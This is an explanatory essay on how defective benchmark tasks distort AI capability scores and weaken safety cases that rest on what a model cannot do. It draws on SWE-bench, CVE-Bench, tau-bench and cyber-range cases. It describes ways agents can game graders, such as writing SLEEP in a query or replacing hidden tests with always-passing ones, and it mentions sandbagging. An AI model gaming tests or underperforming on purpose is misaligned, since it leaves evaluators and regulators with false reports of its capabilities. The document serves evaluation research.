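# Defective test tasks and safety arguments that rest on what an AI model cannot do

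## Safety arguments that rest on what a model cannot do

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and since 2024 several groups have worked out what one might look like for an advanced AI model. The developer states a claim about the model, splits it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. An evaluator, who may be a regulator or an industry committee, then decides whether the whole argument is sound. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets the standard that the probability of the system causing a catastrophe during its period of use must be below an acceptable level, and gives 0.1% as an example.

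The simplest argument that an AI model is safe is that it is not capable enough to cause the harm in question. This is called an inability argument, and the evidence for it is mostly test tasks that the model failed. Developers often rely on it without writing it out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is making this argument implicitly.

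Clymer and colleagues distinguished four kinds of safety argument. The inability argument is that the model could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. The control argument is that monitoring or other measures around the model prevent the outcome, though an unrestricted model might be able to cause it. The trustworthiness argument is that the model is capable of causing harm but will not do so, because it robustly behaves as its developers intend. In the deference argument, people accept the judgment of AI advisers that they have found at least as credible as human experts. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on the four arguments in that order as models grow more powerful.

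Arguments later in that order still involve claims about inability. For a control argument, the developer must show that users and models cannot get around the controls, and AISI expects that arguments from safeguards will usually need some claim about inability too. A model's failures on tests therefore remain part of the evidence in safety cases whose main claim is something else.

In the standard inability argument described by Clymer and colleagues, a red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm with the system, first lists strategies that users or the model itself might pursue. It then designs proxy tasks so that a model unable to do them would also be unable to carry out the strategies. The model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at bringing out the skill. The remaining premises are that fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability the model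 has, that the model will not acquire the ability during deployment, and that the red team is reasonably competitive with real users at finding dangerous strategies. Clymer and colleagues single out this last premise as hard to justify, since outsiders may build better supporting software around the model than the red team did. The argument has no separate premise that a capable model would pass the proxy tasks, so the premise about their design must also include this assumption.

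### From an attack to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through the argument for one kind of harm, cyberattacks. They use two methods throughout. Decomposition splits a claim into parts that together cover it. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with an easier-to-check claim about a similar thing. Substitution works only if the two things are similar enough.

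The safety case's top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The safety case divides this into a claim about novel attacks, which resemble nothing seen before, and a claim about conventional ones. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance and test for them, so the developer promises to monitor for them after release, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. The claim about conventional attacks rests on testing.

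The developer draws up risk models, each of which names a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In the template's main example, an AI model helps a technical non-expert to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer does not need to examine every scenario. It looks for those that demand the least skill, reasoning that a model unable to help with them is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones.

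Evaluators cannot test a model by letting it attack a power grid, so they use proxy tasks instead. Goemans and colleagues use two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver must break into a system and retrieve a "flag", usually a random string hidden there. Evaluators choose a performance threshold for each set by measuring how non-experts and apprentices score without the model's help. The tasks are adequate if a score below the threshold implies that the risk model is of no concern, which evaluators must support with experiments on people or expert judgement. Goemans and colleagues note that commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly. A task that is impossible to pass would serve that purpose, but such a task can also get into a test set without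 any bad intent.

The developer then fixes the evaluation setting. The model may work alone, it may work with hints or oversight from an evaluator, or human participants may attempt the tasks with its help, in what researchers call an uplift experiment. Each setting yields a result, and here the template makes its second substitution, from what the model can do to what the test recorded. Written out, the inference is short:

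1. In this setting, the model's recorded score on the proxy tasks is below the threshold.
2. The evaluation contained no material error, and it drew out the model's abilities as fully as the risk model requires.
3. Therefore the model cannot perform the proxy tasks at the threshold level.

At this step, a model's failure on a task is taken to mean that it lacks the ability. Every claim above it in the template, up to the claim that deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk, depends on that conclusion.

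Goemans and colleagues treat one half of the second premise more thoroughly than the other. The half about drawing out the model's ability has its own branch. Evaluators may have tried too little, with poor prompts or too few tools, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For both possibilities, the template lists evidence to gather and ways that evidence could mislead. For the other half, material errors in the evaluation, the template lists only further evidence, such as independent reviews or secondary analyses, and does not discuss how that check might fail. Goemans and colleagues do advise evaluators to keep refining prompts and supporting software on a set of practice tasks until they observe no more spurious failures. That would expose some faulty tasks, but only in the practice set.

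### The parts of a task and the score

The capture-the-flag challenges in the template are examples of agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions on a computer instead of answering one question. An agent task has instructions that state the goal, the rules and the form the answer should take. It also has an environment, which consists of the machines, files and network connections the model works on, and tools such as a command line or a web browser. There should also be a reference solution, which the model doesn't see, written by the task author to show that the goal can be reached. A grader, usually a program, decides whether the attempt passed.

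In a capture-the-flag challenge, the grader only has to compare the string the model submits with the flag. This makes scoring fast and inexpensive, which is much of the format's appeal to evaluators. But the score alone does not distinguish a model that never understood the target from one that found the vulnerability and then lost its connection, because both attempts are recorded as failures.

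The observed pass rate, written q, is the share of tasks recorded as passed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports pass rates on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that uses real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. Both models did better on Hard than on Medium, which is a little odd. The Medium challenges may be harder than their label, the difference may be chance, or something in some of them may interfere with correct attempts, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

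Pass rates also differ in how they treat repeated attempts. Irregular reports an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra on another of its test sets, and on a third it reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. The number of challenges solved at least once is often more informative for a safety argument, because an attacker can usually try again.

A safety case needs the true pass rate, p, which is the share of tasks the model would pass if every task and every grader were sound. Nobody observes p directly. The developer instead compares the score, q, with a risk threshold, T, the level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards or forbids release. Companies mostly state their thresholds in words. Goemans and colleagues also kept the top level of their template qualitative because, they argue, nobody can yet evaluate numerical risk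 thresholds reliably. At lower levels, where the template uses scores on task sets, they do rely on performance thresholds. In the worked examples that follow, T is a performance threshold, expressed as a pass rate. The developer observes that q is below T and concludes that p is below T.

### Where inability claims stand in late 2026

AISI cautioned that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, because doubts about the tests and the threshold then matter more. In cyber, the leading models have now passed that point.

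A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said the model's preliminary test results were too strong to rule out Critical. The company delayed the release in early August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

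The clearest test came in the following months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the test also had a misconfiguration, so the result does not predict what a member of the public could do with either Astra model. It is still very hard to reconcile with a claim that these two models lack the ability, and AISI said it supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both.

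Zero Energy's designers planted no route into the network, so one might not have existed. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been the only model tested, its failures could have meant either that it lacked the skill or that the network had no way in. The later models' success is strong evidence that there was a way in. A developer who bases a safety argument on a failed task usually has no stronger model to show that the task could be passed.

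OpenAI can no longer base its safety argument on what its newest models cannot do, so it has to argue from safeguards. It reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. In the terms of Clymer and colleagues, OpenAI is moving from inability arguments towards control and trustworthiness arguments.

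Claims about what a model cannot do still matter in safety arguments about novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic defines two thresholds for these risks. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. A model at CB-2 would functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, with some uncertainty. Between these two judgments, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, listed an updated threshold for novel weapons among its changes.

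In November Anthropic again decided that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not trigger CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that the company had not made clear what result would have triggered the threshold. The passages Mowshowitz quotes from Anthropic's system card, which reports its tests of the model, contain evidence for and against the decision. In an exercise with human teams, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed persistent lapses of judgement, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. Yet 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

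The same passages report that the teams had significant operational problems, "not necessarily attributable to model capability" but to particular products and the use of tools. Some of the shortfall cited as evidence of the model's inability may therefore be due to the test, though the quoted results do not establish how much. There are also few automated tasks to check the results against. In its review of the CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR pointed out that Anthropic depends on human-intensive evaluations, and it knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than one from May on designing RNA sequences.

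Besides this claim, Anthropic relies on safeguards and restricted access. Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the generally available Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. But the conclusion that the model falls short of CB-2 is a claim about what it cannot do, and tests like these are the evidence for it.

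A task is defective if its instructions, environment or grader can produce a result that does not reflect what the model can do. Suppose a developer sets T at 50% on a set of 100 tasks, and a model passes 40. The developer concludes that the model cannot do the other 60 and places it below the threshold. Now suppose that the 40 passes were genuine, but ten of the failures came from defective tasks, and the model would have passed sound versions of all ten. Then p is 50%, and the model is at the threshold. The developer sees only q, which is 40%, and does not know which failures, if any, came from defective tasks, so it cannot tell that the model has reached the threshold.

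## How a defective task produces a wrong result, and in which direction

All ten defective tasks in that example lowered the score. Other defects raise it, and some tasks have faults that can raise or lower it. It also matters whether the error concerns a single run or the claim about the whole model.

A false negative is a run (one attempt at one task) recorded as a failure even though the model has the ability being tested. A false positive is a run recorded as a success even though the model did not do what the task should test. If a model exploits the vulnerability in a capture-the-flag challenge but the grader rejects the flag because of a stray space, the run is a false negative. If the model instead finds the flag in a log file that the task author forgot to delete, without exploiting the vulnerability, the run is a false positive.

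The developer's claim that the model is below the threshold, T, rests on the combined results of all the runs. If p is at or above T but q is below it, the claim is wrong and the test has missed a capability. If q is at or above T but p is below it, the test has raised a false alarm. The number of wrong results does not determine whether the claim is wrong. If T is 50% on a test of 100 tasks, a model that can do 20 tasks but passes only 12 has eight false negatives, yet the claim about it is true. A model that can do 52 but passes only 49 has just three false negatives, and the claim is false. A model with ten false negatives and ten false positives gets the correct score because its 20 wrong results cancel out.

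### Defects that hide successes

Many of the best-documented defects come from SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. Each task starts from an issue, a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the developers later fixed. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code. The grader then runs tests that the model never sees, and the edit must pass them all. Some of the tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the edit solves the problem. The rest passed both before and after, so they show whether the edit broke something else. OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own. In 2024 it had software developers screen the tasks, then released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that they considered sound.

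The defect is usually in the tests that came with the fix. The project's developers wrote them to check their own change, often after a discussion that the model cannot read. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that such tests do not define a standard for every possible solution.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one of the tasks that prompted the screening, scikit-learn-14520. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, noticed that one of its functions accepts a setting called `copy` and then ignores it, and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" A programmer who read this might reasonably make the setting work. The project's developers decided to retire it instead, and the test checks that the function issues a warning that says, in exact words, that the setting is unused, has been deprecated since version 0.22 and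 will lose support in version 0.24. The issue doesn't mention a warning. The developers chose the wording while discussing the fix, so even a model that guessed they wanted a warning would still have to match their wording exactly.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples of defective tasks that the screening missed. The first, pylint-4551, concerns a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. The tool ignored type hints, which are labels stating what type of value a variable should hold, and a user filed an issue asking for the diagrams to show them. The original fix put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, but the test file imports the function by name at the start. If a model's solution draws the right diagram using a function with a different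 name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run.

The task description in sympy-18199 leaves out two of the three issues that the tests cover. Sympy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. If a is divisible by p, x = 0 is a solution, but the function missed it. The description mentions only this issue, but the tests come from the original fix, which dealt with all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the issue described and then failed the tests for the other two.

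OpenAI first called the fault in pylint-4551 a narrow test and the fault in sympy-18199 a wide test, and later renamed these categories "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". Both the old and new names fit sympy-18199, because a maintainer could repair the task by deleting the extra tests or by adding the missing issues to the description. Misleading prompts, which OpenAI lists as a separate category, point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests, so a model that follows its instructions carefully may be more likely to fail than one that doesn't.

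A broken environment can make a model fail a task even when its solution is correct. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail just because of the operating system or Python version. Anthropic dropped several tests from SWE-bench Multimodal, a variant with images, because they failed at random on its machines and had nothing to do with the fix being tested.

Other faults develop as a benchmark ages. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer. In its web browser section, 13 of 46 tasks no longer worked because the websites they relied on had changed, and many of the graders still checked for elements of the old pages. This lowered the tested agent's score by 28 percentage points.

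Time limits can also hide successes. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, a model that runs on a slower server gets less done within the limit. Anthropic corrected some of the tasks and raised the limit to four hours, roughly four times the original, and Claude Mythos Preview's score rose from 82% to 92.1%. Because both changed at once, the rerun does not show how much of the rise came from the extra time. A time limit is not always a defect, since some tasks are meant to test speed. But if the safety argument concerns an attacker who can wait, a success after the limit is still evidence against the claim that the model cannot do the task.

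### Defects that create successes

Weak tests have the opposite effect, because they let incorrect fixes pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two weaknesses in SWE-bench's tests. In a coverage gap, the tests never run the code that the edit affects. In a semantic blind spot, they run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. *SWE-ABS* therefore treats passing the tests as necessary for a correct fix but not sufficient. However, pylint-4551 shows that passing isn't always necessary either, since a correct fix can fail the tests.

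*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) also found wrong edits that passed all the developers' tests. In 36.4% of the edits that were certainly wrong, the fault was an additional change to the program's behaviour. In some other cases, vague issue statements had misled the model. Vague instructions can therefore produce false positives as well as hide successes, if the tests are too weak to detect that the model misread the task.

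CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test that asks agents to exploit known flaws in web applications, has the same problem. One technique is to send a database a command that makes it pause if a guess about its contents is correct, then infer the contents from the delays. The grader looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database log, so an agent could pass by writing SLEEP anywhere in its query, even if the database never ran it. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting overestimate at 32.5%.

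They also found that an agent could pass many tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, by doing nothing. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, but the grader only checks that the booking records are unchanged, so an agent that returns an empty response also passes. Such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. These tasks produce false positives. Their goals are impossible by design, but the tasks are not unsolvable as this reference uses the term, because an agent that correctly refuses passes.

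Sometimes the model can see the answer or tamper with the grader. SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the agent's machine. The password stopped the agent from reading the tests but not from replacing them. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could substitute a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) traced about a third of one set of passes on SWE-bench to leaked solutions.

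A single task can have some defects that understate a model's ability and others that overstate it. For example, a test may require a particular function name but barely check what the function does. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026), which audits a newer version of Terminal-Bench, reports four tasks that no model had passed honestly but that an agent could pass by defeating the grader.

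### A rejected solution and an unsolvable task

The common description of a false negative as a success that the test failed to record is accurate when the grader rejects a correct solution. A model that finds the missing root in sympy-18199 has shown the ability that the description asks for, and anyone who reads its edit can see this, even if the grader rejects it.

Some defects make success impossible whatever the model does. In pipeline-tied-weights, one of the tasks that Lue Chee Lip and colleagues examined, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the model had done any substantive work, so there is no correct solution to find in them. We can't tell from these attempts whether the models would have passed a working version of the task. The recorded failures are therefore missing evidence, and counting them as either successes or signs of inability would be unfounded.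 Lue Chee Lip and colleagues take the same view of cases they could not resolve. They treat such a case as one the evidence does not settle, rather than as "halfway" between a hard task and a faulty one.

The earlier example of 100 tasks avoided this difficulty by assuming that the model would have passed sound versions of all ten defective tasks. An auditor who finds ten unsolvable tasks learns that the developer has no usable result for them. This weakens the claim that the model is below the threshold but does not show that the model is above it.

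A reference solution partly helps to tell the cases apart. If it fails, the task may be unsolvable, or the solution may be out of date. If it passes, the task can be solved in at least one way. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues contrast pipeline-tied-weights with a task called iron-codex, which models failed 33 times although the reference solution passed and the infrastructure mostly worked. Those failures are better evidence of inability, but they are not conclusive, because the grader may accept the reference solution and reject other correct ones.

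All three SWE-bench examples have this weakness. The original fix passes in each case, since the developers wrote the tests to go with it, so none of the three is strictly unsolvable. They differ in how likely a model is to supply the missing detail. A model might well think of the name `get_annotation`, and it might extend `nthroot_mod` further than the description asks, but it is very unlikely to write the scikit-learn warning word for word unless it has seen it before.

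### The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 should have failed

A model's training data often contains the details that a defective task leaves out. SWE-bench's projects are public, and developers train models on those projects' code, discussions and release notes. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions the parameter and includes a guess that it appeared around version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, a framework for building websites. OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the release notes.

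A pass is a false positive if the model did not do what the task should test. SWE-bench should test whether a model can work out a fix from the issue and the code. If GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from memory, its pass is a false positive, even though the task's defect would normally cause false negatives.

But the model may have written a working fix and remembered only the name that the tests required. In that case, it would also have passed a sound version of the task, and the recorded pass is correct, though only because the model's memory made up for the defect. The reasoning about `edit_only` is consistent with either explanation. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Mythos Preview derived, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference solution, down to its exact helper functions. That model clearly had the ability, however much its final answer relied on memory.

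Newer models' scores suggest that passes of this sort are no longer rare. OpenAI's reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so on average it must have passed more than 50 of them. Anthropic screened for memorised solutions and concluded that they do not explain the model's improvement over its predecessors, because its lead remained after the suspect tasks were removed. This is good evidence about the lead, but weaker evidence about how the model passed the flawed tasks. Anthropic also notes a pattern consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder problems.

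Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured the effect of familiarity more directly. They disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the code does, by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordering the contents of files and rewriting the code near the bug. The scores of the four models tested fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Because the disguise might have made the tasks harder, the researchers repeated the experiment with issues that arose after the models' release. The models needed more steps when these issues were disguised, but their scores held up. This suggests that part of the original scores came from familiarity with the projects. Three of the four models were small and inexpensive, so the figures may not apply to the most capable ones.

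### The measurement equation

One equation combines the errors in both directions:

q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

Here q is the observed pass rate and p is the true pass rate. The false negative rate, f, is the share of true successes that the test records as failures. The false positive rate, g, is the share of true failures that it records as successes. The term p(1 − f) is the share of tasks that the model can do and gets credit for, and (1 − p)g is the share that it cannot do but gets credit for.

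The same relationship holds for a medical screening test that misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people. Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to correct estimates of how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers. It also applies to graders that are ordinary programs.

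In the example of 100 tasks, the model would have passed 50 if every task were sound, but the test recorded ten of those 50 as failures, so p is 50%, f is 20% and g is zero. The equation gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, as before. If the graders also pass 5% of the tasks that the model cannot do, these false positives add 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points, which makes up for a quarter of the 10 points lost to false negatives and brings the score to 42.5%.

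Whether the errors raise or lower the score depends on the model as well as on the tasks, so the same test set can overstate one model's ability and understate another's. A weak model gives few correct answers that could be wrongly rejected and many incorrect ones that could be wrongly accepted, while the reverse is true of a strong model. Lee and colleagues show that the two effects cancel when the true pass rate, p, equals g/(f + g), where f is the share of correct answers wrongly rejected and g is the share of incorrect answers wrongly accepted. The score is too high when p is below that point and too low when p is above it. With f at 20% and g at 5%, the effects cancel at a true pass rate of 20%. In their own example, f is 10% and g is 30%, so the effects cancel at 75%.

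Rejected solutions and unsolvable tasks both contribute to f, since p counts every task that the model would pass in a sound version, but the contribution from unsolvable tasks is harder to determine. Reviewers can find rejected solutions by reading what the model submitted. For an unsolvable task, they have to estimate whether the model would have succeeded, perhaps from its results on similar tasks that work.

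The rates f and g depend on the model as well as the test set. A model that remembers Django's release notes will lose fewer of its successes to strict tests than an equally skilled model that does not, so its f is lower. Its g may be higher, because it can recall fixes it could not have worked out. A model that is good at finding loopholes in graders will also have a higher g. An auditor who has measured both rates on one model therefore cannot assume that they hold for its successor.

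## Why missed successes undermine an inability argument and false passes do not

An inability argument fails if the model can do what the developer says it cannot. Among scoring errors, only false negatives can hide this from the developer, because they lower the model's score. False positives raise the score, so they may lead the developer to give up a true claim of inability, but they do not support a false one.

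The argument has four premises. First, defects push scores both up and down. Second, a leaderboard compares models, so an error in either direction can mislead its readers. Third, an inability argument makes a one-sided claim, that the true pass rate, p, is below the threshold, T. Fourth, a false pass makes this claim harder to support, while a missed success can make it look supported when it is false. Several authors state one or two of these premises, but none combines all four.

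### Support for the premises

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, used step-by-step records of what agents did to collect errors that overstated or understated their performance. Some agents found the answers to capture-the-flag challenges in blog posts. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

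τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, has both problems. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of its airline tasks, as the previous section described. Kirgis and colleagues examined the same 50 tasks and found errors in 25 of them: nine where the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, eight with ambiguous instructions, and eight with faults in the database or the grading. They then compared 13 agents by the share of tasks that each would pass five times out of five. The average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so on the flawed tasks it must have been only about 1.6%. However, the search began with tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks that the more capable agents failed more often. It was therefore much better suited to finding missed successes than lenient graders.

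OpenAI found both overly strict and overly lenient tests in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. It warned that such flaws can misrepresent safety cases and affect research priorities, but did not distinguish between the two kinds of flaw or say which one threatens a safety case.

Companies make one-sided claims in the reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) describes challenges in which the model must exploit insecure software on a remote server. It calls them "effective rule-out evaluations" because a model without these skills is unlikely to run a cyber operation alone or give experts meaningful help. The card treats success as a minimum requirement, so success would not show that a model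 is dangerous. Only a failure can rule anything out, so a wrongly recorded failure is the error to worry about. The card describes nine of these challenges but gives results out of seven. With seven challenges, a single unsolvable one would lower a perfect model's score by 14 percentage points.

The fourth premise appears in a personal blog post, *Evals narrow and wide* (2025), which calls underestimates of a model's capability "especially dangerous" because they give false assurance. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, similarly warns in its textbook that false negatives could have severe consequences when the property being tested matters for safety.

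METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came closest to turning the asymmetry into a rule. Its example guidelines for testing dangerous capabilities class every bug in a task, in the agent's code or in the infrastructure as a "spurious failure". Evaluators should fix the bug and rerun the task, patch the run and continue, or count the run as a success. They should not choose which runs to exclude or repeat in order to lower the total score, and the guidelines treat a significant drop in the score after such changes as evidence of gaming. The guidelines set a stricter standard for spurious successes, because a developer who wants a low score could declare many successes spurious. Evaluators should alter and rerun such a task only if the code has a clear bug or a new human baseline shows that the task has become significantly easier. METR described these recommendations as informed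 guesses and had not yet tried the full procedure.

The measurement equation, q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g, makes the fourth premise exact. If a test never misses a success, f is zero and q = p + (1 − p)g, which is never less than p. Apart from chance variation, a score below T then guarantees that p is below T, however lenient the graders are. If the test instead never passes a failure, g is zero and q = p(1 − f), which is never more than p. A score below T then does not establish whether p is below T. With T at 50% and f at 20%, every model with a true pass rate of at least 50% but less than 62.5% scores below the threshold.

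### Three models and one threshold

Three hypothetical models have true pass rates of 80%, 60% and 40%, but a fifth of the test's tasks are unsolvable. If each model would have passed its usual share of those tasks had they been sound, it loses a fifth of its score. The last column of the table shows the scores when the unsolvable tasks are replaced with tasks whose graders pass everything.

| Model | True pass rate | Score if a fifth of tasks are unsolvable | Score if a fifth of tasks pass everyone |
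|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 64% | 84% |
| B | 60% | 48% | 68% |
| C | 40% | 32% | 52% |

Either defect leaves the ranking unchanged, so a reader can still tell which model is best, but the gaps between the models shrink from 20 points to 16.

With a threshold of 50%, the two defects have opposite effects. The unsolvable tasks put model B below the threshold although its true pass rate is 60%, so the developer releases B without the safeguards it should have. Lenient tasks could not have caused this error, because they can only raise a model's measured pass rate. They put model C above the threshold when it belongs below, and the developer adds safeguards that C does not need.

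A leaderboard becomes unreliable when errors affect some models more than others. Suppose every task is sound, but leaked answers let model C pass half of the tasks it cannot do. C then scores 70% and overtakes B. The ranking is now wrong, but if the question is whether C is below 50%, the error is only another false alarm.

### Other ways for the claim to fail

Problems other than missed successes can also undermine an inability argument. The developer may have chosen poor proxy tasks, made a weak effort to bring out the model's abilities, or set the threshold in the wrong place. Perfect scoring would not fix any of these, so the asymmetry between missed successes and false passes holds only among scoring errors.

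Weak elicitation can greatly lower a model's score. In CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that when a later project gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Nothing in this account suggests that the original graders misjudged what the model did with the tools it had.

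AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes Google DeepMind for not saying what its thresholds were, or what would change its mind, when it reported cyber results low enough to suggest its models lacked dangerous capabilities. Without a stated threshold T, nobody can work out how many missed successes it would take to overturn the conclusion.

METR's guidelines count some kinds of weak elicitation, such as refusals and badly built tools, as spurious failures alongside task bugs. This makes sense for scoring, since all of them understate what the model can do. But they need different remedies, because better prompts may fix a refusal but can't fix a task that is impossible to pass.

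### Whether tests can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that tests cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities. A completed task shows that the model can do at least that much, but after a failure evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out the best it can do. The model might succeed with more training, better supporting software or a new way of using it, or it might learn the missing skill from information it is given while working. They conclude that failing to find a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that it is absent. If they are right, test failures alone give an inability argument only weak support, even when every task is sound.

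The first half of the argument, that a pass "conclusively establishes" a capability, in their words, holds only if the pass is genuine. The do-nothing agent on τ-bench passed more than a third of the airline tasks, but those passes are no evidence of skill in customer service. False passes make lower bounds on capability unreliable, just as missed successes make upper bounds unreliable.

The second half proves less than its wording suggests. The GPT-4 Turbo example shows that failure with poor tools is weak evidence of inability, but not that failure is still weak evidence after months of serious effort with good tools. Clymer and colleagues agree that showing an absence is harder than showing a presence, but they think a developer can make up for this by fine-tuning the model on the proxy tasks and showing a large margin of safety. They consider GPT-2, an early and weak model, unlikely to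 cause a catastrophe. They want the margin to be large because they think it is hard to rule out that better supporting software will later make a model dangerous.

Barnett and Thiergart also allow a partial exception for misuse, where evaluators need to find only what human attackers could find. Evaluators can also give themselves advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work in principle but that current evaluations fall short. They are more pessimistic about a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator had brought out.

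Some evaluators read scores as upper bounds. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR treated benchmark results as "rough upper-bound estimates" of what the model could do in practice, because agents rarely perform as well in real settings as on benchmarks. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. Treating scores as upper bounds is a reasonable inference from experience for typical use, but an attacker may pick tasks that suit the model and try many times. The usual gap between benchmark and real-world performance is also little evidence about successes that a faulty grader marked as failures.

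### Passes that overstate usefulness

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) is one source of the view that benchmark scores overstate what agents can do. The researchers gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. On average, 38% (±19 points) of its attempts passed the tests written by the projects' own developers. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found that none was good enough to merge as it stood.

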